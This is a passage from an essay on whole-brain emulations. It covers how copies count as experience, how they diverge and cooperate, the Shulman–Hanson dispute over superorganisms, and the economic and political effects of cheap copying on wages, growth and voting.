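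He reaches the same conclusion about a single computer that has unreliable parts but, by luck, runs the whole program correctly. It might produce 0.85 of a mind. Such a run would almost never happen in practice. If each operation had a 99% chance of being right, a program of only a million operations would run without error about once in 10⁴³⁶⁵ attempts.

But full duplication could easily happen by accident. Engineers who need a very reliable computer sometimes run the same program on two processors and compare the results to catch faults. By Bostrom's test, an emulation on such a machine would produce two experiences of every pain, because each processor could carry on without the other. A machine that pooled its duplicate results after every elementary operation would produce only one, so an operator's choice of design would determine how much pain there was.

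### One life many times, or many lives once

In Kent's thought experiment, Alice is 21 and dying, and doctors can scan her brain just in time to emulate the rest of a good life for her in a sealed computer that nobody observes. They could run that same life N times, or run one equally good life for each of N different patients. If each life has value V, both options are worth N × V, and repeating Alice's life is cheaper because it needs only one scan. But Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He sees no reason to care whether the identical runs happen together or one after another.

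He distinguishes "replication futility", the view that repeats add nothing, from "replication inferiority", the view that a repeat adds less than a new life would. An eleventh orange is worth less than the first because the eater has already had ten, but this reason for diminishing value does not apply to the repeats, since no Alice remembers any other. Fairness is a better reason to prefer different people, since it seems unjust to give one patient N lives and the others none. That is enough to justify choosing the N patients even if every Alice is as happy as the first. A preference for different people is therefore weak evidence that the repeats contain no experience.

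Futility seems much less plausible when the life is bad. If Alice's emulated life were agony, few people would say that running it again did no harm. Someone could hold that repeats count for pain but not for happiness, but they would need to explain the difference.

Anyone who discounts repeated lives also has to decide how similar two lives must be for the discount to apply. Kent points out that a life in which one pixel of Alice's vision is briefly the wrong shade can hardly be worth much more than an exact repeat. The discount must then extend to nearly identical lives, and perhaps to those of worker ants or sheep. He warns strongly against applying it to living people, because claims that some group's members are all alike could easily become an excuse for dehumanising them.

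### A thousand copies for an hour

If an operator runs 1,000 copies of Ana, each at 100x, for one clock hour, the rules give amounts of experience that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

| Rule | If the copies are identical | If their experiences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time, every run counts | 100,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Subjective time, each repeat counts half as much as the one before | 200 hours | up to 100,000 hours |
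| Subjective time, identical runs count once | 100 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Clock time, every run counts | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Clock time, identical runs count once | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |

Bostrom and Shulman would choose the first rule, since they hold that two runs contain "twice as much" experience as one and that subjective time is proportional to computing speed. Under the rules that count identical runs once, a small difference between copies can have an oddly large effect. If each of the 1,000 copies began the hour by seeing a differently coloured cup and never forgot it, their states would all differ from then on, and total subjective time would rise from 100 hours to nearly 100,000. Kent's gradual discount avoids this jump, but only if somebody can say how much a remembered colour should count.

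Copies with jobs would rarely stay identical for long, because they would have different clients and problems. The dispute about duplicates would then not affect the total amount of experience, unless near repeats count for less. The total would still be either 1,000 or 100,000 hours, depending on how the dispute about speed is resolved, and the argument about pauses supports the larger figure.

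## How copies come to have different goals, and whether they still cooperate

Copies with different jobs soon have different experiences, but copies can come into conflict even while they are exactly alike. Suppose that on Monday night Ana wants to go on living in her house. On Tuesday each of her two copies still wants to live there herself. The "I" in the goal "that I keep the house" refers to whichever copy holds the goal, so unless they are willing to share, at most one of them can get what she wants.

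In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described how much can depend on the word "I". He had followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He knew that somebody was making a mess, but he did nothing about his own trolley until he realised that he was that shopper. Ana's copies may agree on every fact about the house, the law and each other but still want incompatible things, because each means a different person by "I".

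| Ana's goal on Monday | What her copies want on Tuesday |
|---|---|
| that I live in the house | different things |
| that one of my copies lives in the house | the same thing |
| that my mother gets good care | the same thing, since they have the same mother |
| that I am the one who looks after her | different things |
| that the river is clean | the same thing |

Even copies who share a goal may disagree about who should do the work. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that large groups of selfish people struggle to achieve even what they all want, because each can enjoy the result without helping. Suppose 100 copies share a virtual office, and every hour of maintenance saves each of them five minutes. A copy who does an hour saves the group 500 minutes but gets only five of them, so if she cares only about her own time, she will leave the job to others. Yet if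 everyone did an hour, each would save a net 440 minutes. The copies can manage this without being selfless, since each will do her hour if she values every other copy's time at more than a ninth of her own.

### How quickly copies diverge

Copies whose software contains no randomness stay identical until their inputs differ. Keeping them identical takes some care, because a parallel computer that adds the same numbers in a different order may round the total differently. Any difference spreads quickly. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, report that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those produced another 28, the eighth round would have more extra spikes than the human cortex has neurons. Growth must level off long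 before that, since neurons also inhibit one another, but a single spike could plausibly change the timing of activity across much of the cortex within a second.

A newer experiment in awake mice supports the same conclusion. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to make single neurons fire a few extra times. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the recorded neighbouring neurons fired more, whereas earlier work had put the share that one neuron influences below 1%. The paper is a preprint, and it doesn't measure the effect of one spike because the team stimulated each neuron for a tenth of a second.

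This can happen even if the neurons themselves are not random. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose neurons fire deterministically but whose spike times differ from trial to trial, even during periods when its inputs add no noise. An emulation could behave the same way.

Different spikes don't necessarily mean different thoughts. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably relies on how often neurons fire, because exact timing would be too noisy to use. But cortical activity isn't always that noisy. In mice feeling objects with their whiskers, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues found that more than 70% of the spikes they recorded came within milliseconds of a touch, and that the number of spikes often varied as little as is theoretically possible (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, 2015). A strong stimulus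 might therefore bring two copies' sensory activity back into step. Copies in identical rooms could keep thinking much the same thoughts for a while after their spikes began to differ. Nobody knows how long that would last, but they would probably differ first on choices that hardly matter to them, such as which of two cups to pick up.

Copies' memories differ as soon as they have different experiences, and their skills differ after months of different work. Character seems to change more slowly. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that had tested the same people's personalities more than once. Over about seven years, people's scores correlated at 0.54 in their college years and at about 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70, where 1 would mean that nobody's position relative to the others had changed. If many people aged 50 each split into two copies, and the copies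 then changed independently by as much as living people do, the scores of paired copies would correlate at 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.55, after seven years. Identical twins' scores usually correlate at around 0.5. Some of the apparent change is error in the tests, so the copies would be somewhat more alike than this figure suggests. Copies running at 1,000 times human speed would live through those seven years in about two and a half days.

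Personality is only a rough guide to loyalty, since a conscientious person can be equally conscientious for either side in a dispute. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. He also thinks emulations, secure in belonging to their copy family, would put most of their energy into identifying with a job and a team. After five years, a copy might well side with her colleagues against another copy of herself. Everyday learning could also weaken her loyalty to other copies. If she gives up an evening to help one, she remembers losing the evening but not the relief the other copy felt, so over time she may become less willing to help, even if she still thinks she should.

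### What twins can tell us

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies that anyone has studied. In *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999), 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins played a repeated game in which each player could cooperate with the other or exploit them. The identical twins cooperated more often and for longer.

Other studies find that identical twins also make similar choices. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared pairs of children aged 7 to 13 who had to give matching answers without discussing them. Identical twins agreed more than either fraternal twins or unrelated children of the same age raised in one family. In another experiment, one player proposed how to split a sum of money and the other could accept or leave both with nothing. Scientific American's *Fair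 Play in the Genes* reports that the lowest offer one identical twin would accept helped predict the other's, while for fraternal twins it didn't.

Copies would begin far more alike than identical twins, whose brains differ from before birth and who have no shared memories of being one person. But twins grow up together, so some of their cooperation may come from affection, which two copies who had never met might not feel. The twin studies support a guess that copies would cooperate more readily than strangers when the stakes are small. Twins rarely have equal claims to the same house, job or husband, though, so the studies are weak evidence of what copies would do if each thought these were hers.

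Hanson expects copies to trust their families more than we trust relatives or identical twins. Some of his other forecasts suggest this trust would need protecting. He thinks copy families would discourage members from arguing or competing, that only one member would usually attend any social gathering, and that members would bond better if they avoided meeting directly.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

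Two copies sit in separate rooms, and each decides whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows how many hours of free time one copy gets for each pair of choices.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other copy does, defecting gets her more free time, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. What makes it unusual is that the other player thinks as she does. Let r be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice as she does, whichever choice that is. Her expected free time is then:

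if she cooperates: 3 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r

if she defects: 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r

She can expect more hours from cooperating than from defecting when 3r is greater than 5 − 4r, which means r is above 5/7, or about 71%. If r is 80%, she can expect 2.4 hours from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979), each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other doesn't take the thousand. With these payoffs the threshold is 50.05%, so the other prisoner has to be only slightly more reliable than a coin. Lewis allows the other prisoner to be a replica of any kind, including "a pattern of bits in a computer".

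He argues that this dilemma is the same as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicts you will leave a visible thousand dollars behind. The best way to predict your choice would be to make a replica of you, put it in the same situation and see what it does. This is a thought experiment for people, but anyone with a recent saved state of an emulation could run the test on that emulation.

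### Whether she should cooperate

The formulas for expected free time follow evidential decision theory, which rates an act by the average value of its possible outcomes. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that each outcome is weighted by its probability given that she does the act. Most causal decision theorists agree that this average measures how welcome the news of an act would be, but they deny that she should choose by it.

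Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her choice will cause, and it has no effect on the other copy, who is in another room. If the other copy cooperates, defecting gets her five hours instead of three. If the other copy defects, it gets her one hour instead of none. Lewis would therefore defect even if he were certain that the two would choose alike. Two copies who reasoned this way would get one hour each, when they could have had three. Lewis would reply that neither could have got more by choosing differently, given what the other was doing.

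Leslie (1991) thinks this misses something about exact doubles. He imagines a universe in two halves, with himself in one and a perfect double in the other. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird in his own, because his double must do the same. He calls this "quasi-causing" the double's act. He argues that quasi-causing guarantees the result as well as real causation would, although no influence passes between the two of them.

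Functional decision theory is an attempt to justify cooperation without relying on mere correlation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which can run in more than one place. The paper compares two copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. A copy should therefore consider what would happen if its reasoning ended in "cooperate" wherever that reasoning takes place. Both copies would then cooperate.

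Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory when two things are correlated but neither depends on a decision. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refraining would be evidence against having the lesion but wouldn't prevent cancer, so under their theory a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Copies could be correlated in this way too. Suppose Ana slept badly before the scan, so both copies of her are tired, and both tend to be selfish when tired. If the tiredness acts through mood and not through their reasoning about what to do, a copy following functional decision theory would ignore that part of the correlation.

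*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends the theory to copies that are only partly alike. If two players' decisions are 80% correlated, a player considering cooperation should assume an 80% chance that the other will cooperate too, and should defect if the correlation is too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. The calculation is easy, but justifying it requires saying which function the two players share and what would follow if its output were different. This is hard for copies that have lived apart for ten years, whereas identical programs plainly run the same function. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that something like a formal theory of logical causation would be needed, but doesn't supply one.

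The case for cooperating seems strong to me for copies that split a minute ago, but only in the sense that they will all make the same choice.

 That link weakens as they grow apart, and the theories disagree about what a weaker link is worth.

The disagreement matters less if the copies can prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem if she could do so before the prediction. Ana is in a similar position on Monday. If she can bind both copies to cooperate, her act causes both to cooperate on Tuesday, so a causal decision theorist has no objection.

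### How divergence weakens the case for cooperating

It is easy to overestimate r by looking at how often two copies agree. Suppose two copies have diverged but both remain generous, and each cooperates 95% of the time regardless of what the other does. They will make the same choice about 90% of the time, which looks well above the threshold. But if one defects, the other still cooperates 95% of the time, so defecting brings an average of 4.8 hours and cooperating only 2.85. The better choice depends on how far one copy's choice is evidence about the other's, and two copies can agree very often even when it is no evidence at all.

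Suppose instead that two copies have a probability q of still reasoning in the same way about the dilemma, and that otherwise their choices match only half the time, by luck. Then:

r = q + (1 − q) ÷ 2

For r to exceed 5/7, q must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. If q starts at 1 and loses a tenth of its value each year, the copies have reason to cooperate for about eight years. This rate is invented, and the real one would depend on the question. Copies separated for decades would still agree about simple arithmetic, but copies separated for minutes might disagree on a choice that was finely balanced for Ana.

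Cooperation depends much less on similarity when copies care about each other. If a copy values the other's free time half as much as her own, the threshold for r falls from 71% to 45%. If she values it more than two-thirds as much, cooperating is better whatever the other copy does, so even a causal decision theorist would cooperate. Whether copies cooperate therefore depends partly on whether anyone can make their concern for each other last.

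### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Shulman thinks emulations could keep cooperating. He argues that members of a superorganism might accept deletion for the group's sake even if they saw it as death rather than as losing the memory of a day. He writes that a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

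A group needs to be able to rely on its members' loyalty, so Shulman proposes choosing one saved state and examining it thoroughly, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Every copy started from that state has the same loyalties at first. Each works for a short time and then ends, before experience can change what she cares about, and a fresh copy takes her place.

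The examination is the weak point because it can miss rare betrayals. Suppose a state would betray the group in one of every 10,000 tempting situations. A thousand staged temptations would miss this about 90% of the time. If a billion copies then each faced one real temptation, about 100,000 would betray the group. Emulations might also behave better when they suspect a test. Hanson thinks they would be more loyal in real emergencies too, because they would habitually suspect a simulation. This helps the group as long as real temptations look like tests.

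Shulman also argues that even a selfish person would want her copies to be loyal to one another. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to split into B and C. If B could do C a favour that takes B one hour and saves C three, A would want her to do it, because A cares equally about both. B will do it only if she values C's time at least a third as much as her own. A's best option is to make B and C care about each other as much as about themselves, perhaps through training she has tried out on earlier copies.

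This is a good argument about what A should want, but A may not be able to bring it about. B inherits A's goal "that my own future goes well", but on Tuesday B's own future no longer includes C. So A has to change B's motives rather than just pass on her own. Nobody has tested whether training can do that to an adult mind without damaging it.

Finally, Shulman argues that competition would favor superorganisms. Once wages have fallen close to the cost of hardware, a group with even a modest advantage in productivity could outbid others for computers, and emulations who cared mainly about themselves could no longer afford to run. A superorganism could also maintain restraints that are hard to enforce by law, such as limits on copying. If its researchers produced an improved worker, unlimited copying would soon drive down such workers' wages. Loyal copies would respect the limit, while a copy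 who wanted more descendants of her own would be tempted to cheat. Sotala goes further and suggests that copies without self-interest could cooperate perfectly, without spending anything to prevent betrayal.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers that people can share values completely and still coordinate badly. For example, if two identical copies have to search two buildings and can't communicate, both will choose the same building first. If each tosses a coin instead, they will still choose the same one half the time. Similarity helped the twins because they needed to make the same choice, but it hinders copies that need to make different ones. A simple rule made in advance would solve this case, but a large organisation faces thousands like it every day, and its members can't foresee them all.

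He also points out that values are generally more unified in small units than in large ones, as in an animal's brain compared with its family or species, or a firm compared with a nation. Successful groups often insist on loyalty at small scales but achieve much less of it at large ones. He concludes that emulation groups might be somewhat larger than today's groups, but still smaller than a whole civilisation.

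The pattern is real, but none of the families and nations it describes could copy their members. The human body is a better comparison in that respect. Its tens of trillions of cells cooperate closely, partly because they all descend from one fertilised egg. Each new body starts again from a single cell, much as each of Shulman's workers starts from a single saved state. This suggests that copying and restarting can support cooperation on a huge scale. The comparison is limited, however, because cells function without understanding the purpose of what they do, and most never change function.

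Hanson thinks the main drawback of restarting is lost innovation. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may be hard to merge, so a group that keeps restarting from one central state will use a worker who is good on average but worse at each job than the best specialist. Shulman could reply that a superorganism needs shared values rather than shared skills, so it could examine a separate state for each job. That works only if a person can learn a job without changing what she values. Hanson doubts that values form a separate part of a mind that stays fixed while the rest adapts. The dispute depends heavily on this point, which no experiment on an emulation has tested.

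Hanson also doubts the gains from greater loyalty. Evolution and culture have been fitting human minds to loyal teams for a very long time. He suggests that if we could be more loyal without losing anything else, we probably would be already, so making minds more loyal is likely to reduce something else, such as mental agility. This is plausible but far from certain, because evolution never had exact copies with shared memories among whom it could favour sacrifice.

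His most practical objection is that property rights, contracts and trade already achieve most of what Shulman wants from loyalty. The threat of starvation has long made farmers use their land efficiently without any devotion to one another. An emulation society would need property rights in any case, to stop one copy family from robbing or enslaving another, and applying them within a family would add little to the cost. The objection is convincing for ordinary work, where a court can tell whether someone has done what she promised, but less so for a shared secret or a limit on copying, since cheating may be very hard to detect.

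Outsiders might also prefer not to deal with close-knit copy families. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that industrial economies grew by weakening family clans, even though clan members cooperate well. Clans favoured relatives over better workers and discouraged people from moving to new cities and jobs. He expects firms and cities to be just as wary of copy families, and to avoid relying too much on any one of them. If so, extreme loyalty could be a competitive disadvantage. That would depend on whether a superorganism could do without outside partners, which would be hard for a family descended from one person because it would lack many of the talents it needed.

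### When a copy family is one agent

A superorganism needs more than loyal members to be a single agent. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for a group to be an agent. Any agent has views about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on both to bring the world closer to its goals. A group often meets these conditions through a joint plan. Its members share a goal, each intends to do her part, each does so partly because she expects the others to do theirs, and all of them know this.

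Suppose Ana plans a bridge and then splits into twenty copies, each with one section to design. All of them remember the plan and know that the others do too. They share a record of progress and a rule for changing the plan. If one copy's machine fails, the others notice the missing section and divide it among themselves. Together they have views, a goal and a way to act, so they count as a group agent while the project lasts.

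Suppose a hundred copies of Ana live in different cities and have no common plan. If they all hear the same bad news about a company, they may all sell its shares within minutes, and the price may fall as if one large investor had sold. But if someone prevented half of them from selling, the other half would not sell more to make up for it. The copies are not a group agent, because nothing adjusts their actions to serve a common goal.

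A family that acts together needs a way to form consistent views, which becomes harder as its members diverge. List and Pettit describe a voting puzzle that applies well to copies. For example, three copies might have to decide whether to buy more hardware. They agree that they should buy only if prices are about to rise and the family can afford it.

| | Will prices rise? | Can we afford it? | Should we buy? |
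|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | yes | yes | yes |
| Second copy | yes | no | no |
| Third copy | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each copy's own view is consistent. The family could avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and accepting whatever conclusion follows from them. It would then buy the hardware, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group's view can differ from what most of its members think, and that this is part of what makes the group an agent in its own right.

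Copies that have only just split don't have this problem with consistency, since they would all vote the same way, but they still need a plan and a way to communicate. An ordinary company can satisfy List and Pettit's conditions for group agency even though its employees care mostly about their own lives. Group agency therefore doesn't require the self-sacrifice that defines a superorganism, which fits Hanson's view that people can act together without sharing all their values.

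### Agreements made before copying

Unlike anyone today, an emulation can make an agreement and then be copied into both of the parties who have to keep it. On Monday, before she is copied, Ana can decide that the copy on the first machine will work and end on Wednesday, and that the copy on the second machine will rest and keep the house. Hanson thinks emulations would commonly agree, before they existed as separate copies, to start with certain resources and to end when they could no longer pay for themselves. He expects this to select for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less strongly than a superorganism would select for devotion.

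Ana has good reason to make the terms fair, since she will remember agreeing to them whichever copy she turns out to be. John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of a society as if they didn't know their own place in it. Ana's copies could actually be in that position for a few minutes if they woke in identical rooms and hadn't yet been told which machine they were on. They could confirm or revise Monday's terms before either knew which of them would benefit.

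The working copy may still refuse on Tuesday. She might argue that she never agreed, because she is a new person who began at the split. That argument works only on some views of identity, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that she remembers making the promise. She might also have learned something Ana didn't know, such as that the work is dangerous. Or she might feel differently about ending on Wednesday now that it will happen to her and not to the other copy. On Monday Ana cared about both copies' futures. The working copy has inherited Ana's self-directed goals, but they no longer cover the copy who gets the house.

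Penalties can enforce many agreements. If breaking one would gain a copy $50,000, and a court would catch her 80% of the time, a fine of more than $62,500 would make her lose money on average. But a copy who is due to end on Wednesday owns nothing and has no later income to lose, so a fine would not deter her. Fines are therefore least effective for the agreements that require the most of a copy. An operator would have to rely on her sincere acceptance or else end her by force.

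A partial comparison is the instructions people sometimes write to refuse treatment if they develop dementia. A patient who wrote them may later seem content and want to live. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that doctors should follow the earlier instructions, because they express the person's own view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this neglects the interests of the patient as she is now. Dworkin's argument depends on the patient no longer being able to form such a view. The working copy can form one as well as Ana could, and she knows everything Ana knew plus what happened on Tuesday. If she clearly refuses to end, the case for holding her to Monday's promise is much weaker than the case for following a dementia patient's earlier instructions.

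Ana could avoid much of the conflict by offering the working copy slow retirement instead of deletion. Slow retirement costs very little per clock hour, so the resting copy could use the house to pay for it. The working copy would still lose the home she remembers, but she would have far less reason to break the agreement. A fine would also deter her again, because she would have a future to lose.

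## How copying and speed change wages, votes and power

When Ana agrees on Monday to a copy's terms of work, she also affects the pay of everyone else in her trade. In his Extropy article, Hanson considers an emulated contract lawyer who neither wants nor minds having copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start from scratch because the original keeps her spouse, job and possessions. The lawyer agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living, so its wages must cover its hardware and some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow money to buy its own computer and repay the loan from its wages.

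The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so unless somebody stops her, the lawyer keeps agreeing until another copy would earn less than her minimum. A few such lawyers are enough to bring fees down, as long as there are too many of them to collude. There would then be more contract lawyers than before, most of them copies of whoever accepted the lowest pay, and many of the original lawyers would have lost their jobs.

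### Lower pay and higher output

Wages can fall while output grows. Suppose a million programmers each earn $100,000 a year, and running an emulated programmer costs $10,000 a year, including power. Half of the industry's income goes to programmers and half to the owners of its other capital. Output rises with the square root of the number of programmers, because each new one has less capital to work with. Employers add copies until the wage falls to $10,000.

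| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 1 million | 100 million |
| Wage | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Total output | $200 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Paid to programmers | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Paid to owners of other capital | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |

The copies spend their pay on hardware. The original million programmers lose $90 billion a year in wages, while the owners of capital gain $900 billion. The programmers would break even if they owned a tenth of that capital.

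Speed alone could have the same effect. A hundred thousand emulations who never copied themselves could do the work of 100 million people by running at 1,000 times human speed. A law that limited copying but not speed would therefore protect wages only in jobs that involve a lot of waiting.

The $10,000 cost is the most doubtful number in the example. At today's efficiency, an emulation with the simplest neurons would draw 4 megawatts, which would cost $3.5 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with a hundredth of that energy use, electricity would cost $35,000 a year, and copies could not undercut people who would work for less.

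Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts the argument into a standard growth model, with emulations as one kind of machine worker:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, K ordinary capital and M ordinary computers. Labour is the sum of human and machine workers. At first machine workers cost too much to build, and better computers raise wages by making human work more valuable. Once machine workers are worth building, investors build them until their wages only just repay the cost. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices. If those halved every two years, a wage of $10,000 would be about $310 ten years later. From that point on:

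growth = (growth of A + (α + γ) × rate at which computer prices fall) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumes general technology improves by 1% a year. With computer prices halving every two years, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

In this formula, most of the growth comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, growth would settle at 1% ÷ 0.23, or about 4.3% a year, the same as before. Copying would still cause one large expansion, but in this model it could not sustain growth of 45% a year. Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, and raising α, β and γ by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. But he also assumes that new capital can be used immediately and never wears out.

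If customers would pay for some services only when a human performed them, human wages could keep rising with the economy. Recent economic work on AI allows for a similar range of outcomes. Restrepo (2025) concludes in *We Won't be Missed* that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would greatly raise growth, but wages might rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. The rise in output therefore seems more certain than the fall in wages.

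### Could the economy double every month?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson goes much further and chooses a doubling time of one month. Bryan Caplan's Econlib review quotes two of Hanson's reasons. A 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days, and if the other half took ten times as long, it could reproduce itself in five weeks. Hanson also notes that economies grew much faster with farming than with foraging, and much faster again with industry. Another jump of the same size would give a doubling time between a week and a month.

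Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, natural resources and any task that emulations do badly and people have to do at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate of the world economy. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. He says bottlenecks might delay the emulation era, but a city or nation that removed them might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answers on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling requires removing a series of bottlenecks that arrive faster and faster.

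A calculation about energy supports Caplan here. An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. If energy use grew in proportion from today's rate of about 20 terawatts, after a year it would equal about half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An emulation economy could start smaller and waste less energy, but it could not double every month for long. The calculation does not rule out growth several times faster than today's.

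### Who would be copied

Most workers could be copies of a few people, because scanning someone costs a lot and copying an emulation costs little. A company that can copy an excellent contract lawyer gains little by scanning the second best. Hanson suggests in his Extropy article that if scanning were expensive, or if even the first emulations ran very fast, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. The first people scanned would gain experience before anyone else arrived, and employers would already know how well they worked. He argues that delaying emulation would increase this advantage, because the first emulations would then start on faster and cheaper computers.

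Those first few people's characters would matter as much as their skills. As wages fell, only people who valued life even when it was hard would keep agreeing to be copied. Lenders would also look for these people, because they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson concludes that the most common values would soon be those of the few people willing to work for the lowest wages.

Caplan expects employers to pick what he calls robot-like people, humble workaholics with little personal life. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, he adds that docile slaves are the most profitable because their owners spend nothing on frightening them. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes his view that "the entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated". Hanson challenged him to test this claim on five random pages of *Age of Em*. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan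 judged the book 80% wrong, while Hanson counted only 63% from Caplan's own answers.

Caplan also thinks that owners would use fear on less docile emulations. Past slave owners seldom knew how much a slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. Caplan writes in another post for Econlib (2016) that an owner of emulations could make a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives" and see what they achieved, then use the results to decide what to demand from all the other copies.

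Hanson answers that most people in history were not slaves, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He compares emulations to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with pain. Caplan objects that the research on motivation covers workers who can quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. Hanson also notes that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

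A volunteer's expectations give emulations little protection, since they don't bind a later owner or a thief. Caplan's argument about information is strong for repetitive work such as processing insurance claims, because an owner can test one copy to learn what every copy can do. It is much weaker for research, because an owner can't know how quickly a copy could prove a new theorem until some copy has proved it, and by then he has the proof.

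Emulations could also lose most of their freedom without anyone using force. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, and says a slave has lost all three. A copy that owes most of its wages to a lender has mainly lost control of its income. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could copy herself into "an enormous exploited underclass", and conclude that informed consent is not enough to protect such minds.

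### What ownership and limits on copying would change

In Hanson's growth model, biological people can become much richer if they keep a fixed share of all capital. His *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) forecasts that emulation cities would probably be toxic to biological people, who would still control most of the rest of the Earth and mostly live comfortably on their investments. Caplan agrees that biological people would be extremely wealthy, and compares them to shareholders in a car company who don't assemble the cars. These investment gains wouldn't help someone who owns nothing and lives on a wage.

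In his Extropy article, Hanson proposes that people who expect emulation should sell part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. If too few did so in time, he would rather tax emulations and copies and compensate those who had lost out than ban copying. He admits that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

The law could instead limit copying. If it allowed only 10 million programmers in the invented example, the wage would be about $31,600 and output $632 billion. People would keep more of their pay, but the industry would produce less than a third of what it could. Permits to make copies would also become a new kind of property, because each copy would earn $21,600 a year more than its hardware costs, and the permit holder could demand most of that. To be effective, the limit would have to count a mind running at 1,000x speed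 as a thousand workers.

A minimum endowment would help the copies themselves. If the law required every new copy to receive $100,000, and the money earned 5% a year, a copy with a yearly wage of $10,000 would have $15,000 a year to live on. Creators who could not recover the endowment would make fewer copies, which would also keep wages up. Without such a rule, competition would favour copies that started life in debt.

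### Voters who can make more voters

Suppose one side is winning an election by 51 million votes to 49 million. On the morning of the vote, a rich supporter of the losing side starts three million copies of herself. At $10,000 a year per copy, the hardware costs about $82 million for the day, and her side wins by a million votes. She ends the copies that evening. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote.

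A waiting period would not prevent this trick. If copies had to exist for a year before voting, she could make them a year early and keep them in storage. The law would have to require the copies to be active for the whole year, which would raise her bill to $30 billion.

Copying can dilute state payments just as it can dilute votes. If a basic income fund pays out $1 trillion a year to 100 million people, each gets $10,000. If 900 million copies join, everyone gets $1,000. Copies could live on that if their hardware were cheap enough, but people could not. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that giving money to whoever would benefit most would be even worse for people. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life when used for them.

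They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it can get far more well-being than any human from the same resources, and a "super-patient" if its interests count for more because it has a higher moral status. Some philosophers deny that anything could have a higher moral status than a human. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1974 with his "utility monsters", who gain so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to them.

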